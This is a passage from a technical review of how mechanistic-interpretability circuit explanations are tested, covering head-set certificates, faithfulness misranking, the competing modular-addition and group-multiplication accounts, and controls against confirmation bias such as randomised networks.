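| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 | 656 |

Both claims are true, but establishing the one about GPT-2 small takes 240 times as much work as establishing the one about seed 81, because 90.5% is so close to the threshold. The threshold is also arbitrary. With a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads.

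These results are more encouraging than the counts for logic gates. In every model, only one combination of the smallest sufficient size passed. In the five re-seeded models, this was the only passing pair among all 144 heads. In GPT-2 small, it was a set of three heads, all of which Wang and colleagues had identified by other means as S-inhibition heads in their circuit. So a strict enough criterion can narrow the candidates of a given size to one set of heads. But larger sets also pass, and the criterion doesn't specify what the heads compute.

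The usual practice is much less careful than these certificates. A researcher measures every candidate set on one batch of prompts and reports whether the best one passes, but the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still produced a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

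He and colleagues instead update the evidence for each candidate after every trial, average it across the candidates, and stop when the average reaches 20 to 1. A false claim will provably reach that level at most 5% of the time, however long the experiment runs. When the method was run 3,600 times on false claims about the language models, the average never reached 20 to 1.

The researchers also used the method on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, after registering each claim and the number of trials they expected it to take. They established 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of these took a number of trials within the predicted range. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Establishing an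 exact number takes many trials because it requires ruling out every smaller set of heads. Ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials or slightly more.

This removes false positives caused by chance, but a false explanation can still pass if it predicts the same result as the true one on every trial. For example, "these IOI heads signal which name was repeated" and "these IOI heads write the answer directly" both predict that patching the heads changes the answer.

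### Networks whose mechanism is known

If researchers know a network's mechanism in advance, they can check directly whether a method finds it. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023 for this purpose, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know where each step is. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled this way to compare ablations. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, though, so a method could succeed on a compiled model and fail on a trained one.

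InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) aims for more realistic weights. Its models learn by gradient descent, but training also rewards a match between the effect of patching a chosen part of the network and the effect of changing the corresponding variable in a chosen algorithm. It also penalizes any effect the rest of the network has on the output. The evidence for the "known" mechanism is therefore that the model passes patching tests, the same kind of evidence circuit researchers use elsewhere. InterpBench is a fair test of a search method, but a weaker test of patching itself.

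In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on shared tasks, mostly in ordinary pretrained models. One part scores methods for finding circuits. The best of these estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The other part scores methods for locating the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best there, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Nobody knows the true circuit for most of these models, so a high score for finding circuits means only that a method's circuit behaves well under the benchmark's interventions.

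Even with a known circuit, researchers have to decide what counts as recovering it. The simplest measure is overlap, the share of the known parts that the method found. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed why this can mislead. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, too many to patch one by one on a large scale. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all their effects at once from the slope of the loss. If $z$ is a connection's activation on the original prompt and $z'$ its activation on the altered one, the estimate is

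$$(z'-z)^\top\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at the receiving component. The slope can be zero on the original prompt even when the full change from $z$ to $z'$ would have a large effect. EAP-IG, a variant that Hanna and colleagues proposed, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. Both methods found most of the components in reference circuits, but on many tasks the EAP circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Finding most of the right parts is not enough if a few of the missing connections are essential.

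The alternative is to compare behaviour. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI. They forced every circuit to be the same size as the known or published one. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. (Edge-SP is a method that learns which connections to keep.)

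| Circuit | InterpBench, average of ten tasks | InterpBench, lowest task | IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or published | 99.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| EAP | 86.7% | 25.8% | 90.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Edge-SP | 98.2% | 93.9% | 85.6% |

Three of the methods do well on InterpBench, and EAP-IG's circuits match the models' answers more often than the known circuits do. High agreement with a model therefore can't show that a method has recovered its mechanism. EAP-IG's circuits may score higher because the trained networks make some use of connections outside the known circuits. Consistent with this, the known circuit agrees with the full model slightly less than 100% of the time on most of the tasks.

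The ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. Makou and colleagues found that on the copying task in the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. The two studies built circuits from the EAP-IG scores differently, and Makou and colleagues selected the highest-scoring connections even if they did not form complete paths.

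### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Most automated methods look for the circuit with the best faithfulness score, assuming that a better search will find a better explanation. Geng and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the better of two given circuits. They took the known and published circuits and swapped some of their components for others, keeping the size the same. They scored each version by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's on 100 prompts. They also measured how often each version's answers matched the model's on 100 different prompts. The score *misranks* a pair if it is better for the circuit that matches less often.

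In comparisons between the known InterpBench circuits, which the networks were trained to use, and altered versions of them, the average misranking rate over the ten tasks was about 3% with resampling, 5% with mean ablation and 31% with zero ablation. On one task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons, and the altered circuits it ranked above the known one matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

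The score also misranked circuits found by the four search methods. On the tasks in pretrained language models, it ranked the worse of two circuits from the same method higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with resampling. Replacing KL divergence with a difference in logits or probabilities gave similar rates.

The resampling errors are less serious than the figures suggest. In the experiment with altered circuits in pretrained models, the median loss from following the wrong ranking was one percentage point, and only 333 of 2,879 misrankings led to a loss of five points or more. With 100 prompts, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason, since a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger shift elsewhere leaves it unchanged. The errors under zero ablation are more serious, with a median loss of 14 points,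 which supports the earlier objections to that method.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they no longer compute what they compute in the intact model. A circuit can then rank higher because it performs better with the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored the intact model's values on some of the ablated connections. This reversed 96 of them, and the reversals also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections into a single component.

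The restorations show that small changes in context can change which circuit scores higher. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair. Measuring how often the same search can reverse a correct ranking would provide a useful comparison.

A circuit that agrees more often with the model's answers does not necessarily describe its mechanism more accurately. Geng and colleagues measured agreement under resampling, which also distorts the context. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit matched the model's answers 97.3% of the time, while EAP-IG's circuits averaged 99.8%. A search that maximised agreement would therefore rank those circuits above the known one.

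## Revised explanations of modular addition and group multiplication

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number $P$, so that 5 + 4 = 2 when $P=7$. Since 2023, researchers have several times revised their explanations of networks that learned this task, even though it ought to be an ideal test case for circuit explanations. They know all the right answers, a one-layer network can learn the task, and they can run that network on every possible input. They have also revised their explanations of networks that learned a more general task, multiplying the elements of a group.

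### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs first and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

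According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$ for a few whole numbers $k$, where $w_k=2\pi k/P$. It does the same for $b$. Each $k$, or *frequency*, arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$.
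3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\sum_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, two frequencies give these logits:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
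| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer, 2, leads by 0.38 with the first frequency alone and by 1.60 with both. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, so the network needs several.

| Evidence from | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | frequencies of significant size in the embedding | 6 of 56, of which later layers mainly use 5 |
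| Weights | part of the map from neurons to logits that the sines and cosines of those 5 leave out | under 0.55% of its norm |
| Activations | variance explained by $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, where the output weights read the MLP | 93–98% |
| Activations | neurons with over 85% of their variance explained by one frequency | 433 of 512 |
| Activations | variance in the logits explained by five cosines | 95% |
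| Ablation | remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | loss falls by 70% |
| Ablation | remove the ten sine and cosine directions from the MLP's output | loss rises from almost zero to 5.27 |

A loss of 5.27 is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers, which gives 4.73. Nanda and colleagues also found broadly consistent results with other prime moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. This evidence is much more thorough than any for the IOI circuit.

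### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which could only add the two numbers' embeddings together. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. The transformer with ordinary attention added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method called the *clock* in the paper. The one with constant attention used a different method, called the *pizza*.

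The pizza method takes the midpoint between $a$ and $b$ on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, rather than the products of sines and cosines that the clock algorithm needs.

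The two methods give different logits:

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. All the pairs below add up to 2 modulo 7, and the table gives the logit for that answer.

| Pair | Clock, any $k$ | Pizza, $k=1$ | Pizza, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
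| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

When $k=1$, 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre, where the lines are hard to distinguish. When $k=2$, the numbers are in a different order and 6 and 3 are next to each other, so their midpoint is far from the centre and the logit is 0.90. A pizza network can therefore use one circle to compensate for pairs that are weak on another.

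Perfect accuracy, circular embeddings and a small number of frequencies fit both methods. Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to separate them.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy using only the three largest circles | 100% | 91.4% |

*Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that the logits depend mostly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. In a perfect clock, the correct answers' logits would all be equal, so the ratio would be undefined. In real clocks they vary somewhat, and this variation turned out to depend on $a+b$, which the clock formula had not predicted. Zhong and colleagues suspect that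 an imperfect final step causes the variation.

*Gradient symmetry* measures whether changing $a$'s embedding affects a logit in the same way as changing $b$'s. It can rule out the clock but is weaker evidence for the pizza. A network with constant attention first adds the two embeddings, so its design almost guarantees symmetric gradients.

The most direct comparison fits each formula to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula scores this high despite being wrong because the extra factor in the pizza formula is never negative. That factor averages about 0.64 and its square averages 0.5, so the best-fitting clock formula would explain $0.64^2/0.5$, or about 81%, of the variance in logits that followed the pizza formula exactly. Someone who had not thought of the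 pizza formula could easily take such a score as support for the clock.

The same calculation supports Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network. They found that the clock's terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits, more than a pure pizza would allow. The clock therefore still looks right for that network, but it would be a mistake to assume that every network trained on modular addition uses it.

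Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention part-way between constant and ordinary. The method these networks learned switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention became less constant, and in wider networks the switch came closer to ordinary attention. Some networks may use both methods, on different circles. One transformer with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 used the pizza method, so we can't tell which method a network uses from its architecture either.

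Even these two methods cover only some of the networks. By a strict cut-off, 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later work.

### Multiplying permutations

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing (the identity), and an inverse for every element. The numbers modulo $P$ form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

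Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to groups in general. Their explanation uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element $x$ so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements. They claimed that the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $z$ the logit

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z^{-1})\big),$$

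where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If $z$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the clock again.

Chughtai and colleagues' main example was a network with one hidden layer trained on $S_5$. It used a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd, and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the standard representation of the product $xy$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. They then ran similar checks on MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, and concluded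 that all the networks used this algorithm.

Some of their figures supported the explanation less well. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while the separate inputs accounted for 77%. The explanation also left open how ReLU neurons could multiply two matrices. For transformers that added modulo 113, keeping only the terms in the explanation raised the average loss from 0.0000003 to 0.02. The networks would still have been right nearly every time, but the explanation left out part of what they computed.

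### Cosets as a rival explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They also first noticed that the activations were concentrated on particular representations. They then found that the input to most individual neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to *cosets*. One coset of $S_5$, for example, contains all the permutations that send 1 to 5.

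A neuron can test whether a product belongs to this coset without multiplying any matrices. Let $xy$ mean "do $y$, then $x$", and give objects 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, in that order. The neuron takes the value of the object that $x$ sends to 5 and subtracts the value of the object that $y$ sends 1 to. If $y$ sends 1 to 2 and $x$ sends 2 to 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the product sends 1 to 5. If $y$ sends 1 to 4 instead, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the product sends 1 somewhere else. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of objects, are enough to identify the product.

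This explanation accounts for most of the earlier evidence. Stander and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of cosets they observed, counting how many cosets $xy$ and $z$ share also produces logits that correlate with the traces, so this correlation could not distinguish the two explanations. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are just 1s and −1s.

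They tested their own explanation on 128 networks trained on $S_5$. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of them and lowered it to 98% or 99% in the other two. They also made some changes to the networks that should break the mechanism and others that should leave it intact.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ | 1% |
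| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result occurs because the neurons only need to distinguish zero from everything else, and the absolute value does this better than ReLU. Stander and colleagues argued that the representation algorithm would not have predicted this result.

### Checking the rivals with proofs

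Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both explanations described individual neurons correctly. In every network they examined, each neuron followed a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. However, neither fact determines how the neurons work together. For example, many choices of values make a neuron's total zero for the right products, but some also bring it close to zero for many wrong ones.

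Wu and colleagues filled this gap with *ρ-sets*, finite sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation rearranges them as it would rearrange five objects. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, or several neurons that share the job. Together they give candidate $z$ the logit

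$$-\sum_{b,b'}\big(b\cdot\rho(g)b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v\cdot(b-b')\big],\qquad g=x^{-1}zy^{-1},$$

up to scale, where $b$ and $b'$ run over the five vectors and $v$ is a vector that all the neurons share. The element $g$ is the identity exactly when $z=xy$.

If the five vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two different ones is −¼. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{constant}-\tfrac54\sum_b\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v\cdot(\rho(g)b-b)\big].$$

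The sum is a penalty for wrong answers. For the right answer, $\rho(g)$ leaves every vector in place, so the penalty is zero. A wrong answer rearranges the five values $v\cdot b$. Their total stays the same, so if any of them change, at least one must rise, and that makes the penalty positive. (This assumes that the five values are all different.)

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a compact proof of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. They did the same for the coset explanation and compared the results on 100 networks trained on $S_5$.

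| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks with no visible departure from the explanation | 91.7% |

The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did differ from the explanation. In some, the vector $v$ varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

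The ρ-sets also explain a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, although a simple measure of complexity did not predict this. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The sizes of the smallest ρ-sets also match the ranking of the other representations of $S_5$ by how often networks learn them.

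The coset proof's failure does not refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal account into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Their other check weakens the original evidence more. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset mechanism and got results in the same direction as the originals. The interventions could have exposed some false explanations, but their results only weakly support the coset explanation.

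### Later attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers called a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

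A prime such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on one frequency's circle. In the example modulo 7, the first frequency gives positive logits to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and only the right answer, 2, is in both sets.

This predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If $m$ frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $q$ whenever

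$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $\delta=0.1$ and $q=0.9$, six frequencies are enough for $n=113$ and nine for a modulus a hundred times larger. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The small number of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found also depends on the architecture. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derived the weights of a simpler network, and that solution uses a complete set of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs do use about $n/2$ frequencies, but that networks with another layer or a trainable embedding use far fewer.

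The shared description seems correct but incomplete, and it does not make the clock and the pizza the same mechanism. A description can fit two networks because it omits the step where they differ, as with networks A and B, which both add three numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) locates Zhong and colleagues' distinction in the vector that leaves the attention layer. That vector encodes the sum of the angles if the network is a clock and the plain sum of the embeddings if it is a pizza. To predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong, one still needs to know whether it is a clock or a pizza.

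McCracken and colleagues also suggest that approximate cosets could explain networks trained on other groups, but present this as a conjecture to test. They say the coset results refuted Chughtai and colleagues' claim of a universal algorithm. Wu and colleagues' findings support a milder conclusion, since the representations were present in the networks and the coset explanation was also incomplete.

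More recent papers still rely on evidence that fits several accounts. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies, and cites Zhong and colleagues among them. But most of Zhong and colleagues' networks missed the cut-off for circular embeddings, and a circle fits both the clock and the pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied Nanda and colleagues' analysis to an image-generating model that had learned to add, and found that trigonometric identities explained its activations well. Such a fit supports the clock in particular only if it is clearly better than the 81% that a pizza could produce.

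### What went wrong each time

| Explanation | Test it passed | Later result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | weights, activations and ablations agreed | similar networks used the pizza | people extended it beyond the networks studied |
| Matrix multiplication | traces fitted the logits, and ablations had the expected effects | cosets predicted similar logits, and Stander and colleagues found almost no matrix multiplication | a missing rival, and measures that both explanations could pass |
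| Cosets | ablations and interventions on 128 networks | the interventions gave similar results where the explanation was false | a test that did not discriminate |
| ρ-sets | a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks | the same proof guaranteed nothing for about half | the explanation did not cover all the networks |

Training with more seeds would not have fixed the problem with the coset explanation, because Stander and colleagues already had 128 networks and the weakness was in their interventions. For the clock explanation, though, studying a wider range of architectures revealed the pizza algorithm.

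None of this shows that the researchers were biased towards their own explanations. Chughtai and colleagues published the results that puzzled them, and Wu and colleagues reported that their proof failed on half of their networks. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda, who co-wrote the paper they were criticising with him, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

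## Controls against confirmation bias

Researchers' expectations can affect the result even when they don't want a particular answer. In every circuit study, they choose a task, prompts, measurements and names for the parts, and someone who already has an explanation in mind can easily make choices that favour it. The usual tests don't correct for this by themselves, because the same person often designs them.

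### Where expectations enter

Researchers like to study tasks with a known algorithm, because they can recognise that algorithm if the network uses it. They may then think they have found it even when the network does something else. In one documented case, Braun and colleagues' method returned the mechanism they expected in the compressed-computation network, which probably doesn't use it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn of a wider bias towards elegant algorithms, since a network may use a crude rule that gives the right answers. They offer this as advice and don't measure the bias experimentally.

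A researcher who writes prompts with only one rule in mind can miss a mistake. For example, Drori's sentences about a man and a woman could not distinguish the full model's rule from the one many of his pruned circuits used. He saw the difference only when he tried sentences about two people of the same gender.

The choice of metric and ablation leaves even more room for confirmation bias. Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices can change the IOI circuit's score, but they didn't show that anyone had made them after seeing the scores. Lan and colleagues illustrate how a metric can mislead with an invented medical study that measures only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a model gives equal logits to "urgent", "non-urgent" and a third word, so each has a probability of one third. If patching a component eliminates the third word and changes nothing else, the probability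 of "urgent" rises to one half, even though its logit is still equal to that of "non-urgent".

Choosing a circuit after measuring many candidates can bias the test in its favor. In He and colleagues' tests, a set of heads that should have narrowly failed often passed when the researchers used the same prompts to select it and to test it.

Naming a component based on the examples that activate it most strongly can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that single neurons in BERT, an early language model, can appear to encode a simple concept when they do not. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron shared one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another.

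Researchers can also be tempted to stop once their explanation scores well. Redwood Research kept investigating after its explanation of the parenthesis network had scored well, and found a missing check. But one of the method's developers later admitted that a high enough score would have satisfied him. His remark is evidence of the temptation, but not of how often researchers stop too soon.

### Untrained and randomised networks

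*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and checking whether the analysis still produces an explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the analysis, which was standard at the time, tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

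The comparison gives a p-value. The researcher computes a score $T$ for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and then computes the same score $T_b$ for each of $B$ randomised networks:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

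Méloux and colleagues tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks in each case.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result without the control | Result against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | every layer far better than guessing | no layer reliably better |
| Part of speech | BERT | accuracy peaks in the middle layers | only the middle layers reliably better |
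| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | the embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance | the last layers reliably better |

Despite the part-of-speech result, the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing therefore credits the network's layers with information that was already in the embeddings. In the geography test, the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, so any advantage the trained network had over them had to come from the later layers.

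Probes only read information, so these results don't directly concern circuits. The closest evidence about mechanisms comes from Sutter and colleagues, who used reversible maps to align the IOI algorithm perfectly with models with random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge where each feature was active. In many settings, its judgements were about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones. They were no better than chance in a further control, where each word received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

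Descriptions of features in randomised models can be accurate. A feature that is active only on the word "store" is easy to describe correctly, and a random network can contain such a feature because each word still enters the network as the same vector each time. Heap and colleagues found that features in randomised models were usually active on one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if the model had learned more abstract concepts. The score measured whether a description fitted the activations, so a researcher hoping to find learned concepts could easily read too much into it. The problem also depends on the model, since the gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest one.

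Comparing a trained network with random ones can rule out explanations that come entirely from the method, the architecture or the input data. It is much less useful for catching a wrong explanation of a mechanism the network did learn. For example, the clock formula fitted a pizza network fairly well, and an untrained network would probably score far lower, so the wrong formula would pass the test. A partly trained network, or one with a single layer randomised, can be a closer comparison, but each tests something slightly different. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which comparison they used.

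### Random circuits and formal tests

A circuit might score well because it is large, or because almost any components in the same layers would work as well. Researchers can check this by comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small until only a compact circuit remained, then tested the program on seven behaviours not used in its training. For choosing the right pronoun after a person's name, the program kept 628 of about 32,000 connections, and the resulting circuit scored 0.997 for faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours.

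This control is easy to pass when circuits are so sparse. The pronoun circuit contains about 2% of the network's connections. If the random connections come from the whole network, a given path of three connections has about an eight-in-a-million chance of surviving, so a random circuit can carry little information. A random circuit that keeps the same number of connections in each layer would be a harder comparison.

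Huang compared the five chosen heads with sets of heads from the same layers, which had a larger average effect than sets from the whole model. Huang excluded the chosen heads from the layer-matched sets so that no head could be part of its own control.

Khadka also checked whether the circuits contained the heads named in earlier studies, and found nearly all of them. This is reassuring about the search program but a poor control for confirmation bias, because a circuit that corrected a mistake in the published account would score worse than one that repeated it.

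*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces informal comparisons with three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit does as well as the full model on random inputs from the task.
- *Independence* asks whether the performance of everything outside the circuit is unrelated to the performance of the full model. If the two rise and fall together, the circuit has left out something relevant.
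- *Minimality* asks whether each connection is necessary. The researcher adds random connections to the circuit and compares the effect of removing one of those with the effect of removing an original connection.

The minimality test needs a correction when it covers many connections, because testing 100 necessary connections at the 5% level would wrongly mark about five as unnecessary. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to detect a problem, which is more likely with a small sample. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also reports how large a problem the test could have detected.

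### Inputs that break the circuit

A circuit can match the model well on average even when their outputs differ completely on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the inputs on which the outputs differ most. One of the tasks it covers is continuing a docstring, a comment that describes the arguments of a Python function in order.

In one of the worst cases, the function's last four arguments are "context", "user", "tag" and "error", and the docstring has already described "context" and "user". The full model correctly predicts "tag", with a much higher logit than any other token. The circuit predicts "result", an argument from earlier in the function's list. In another case the right answer is "found", but the circuit predicts "url", which the docstring has already described. Both times the circuit predicts one of the function's arguments, but the wrong one, which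 suggests that it is missing part of whatever tracks their order.

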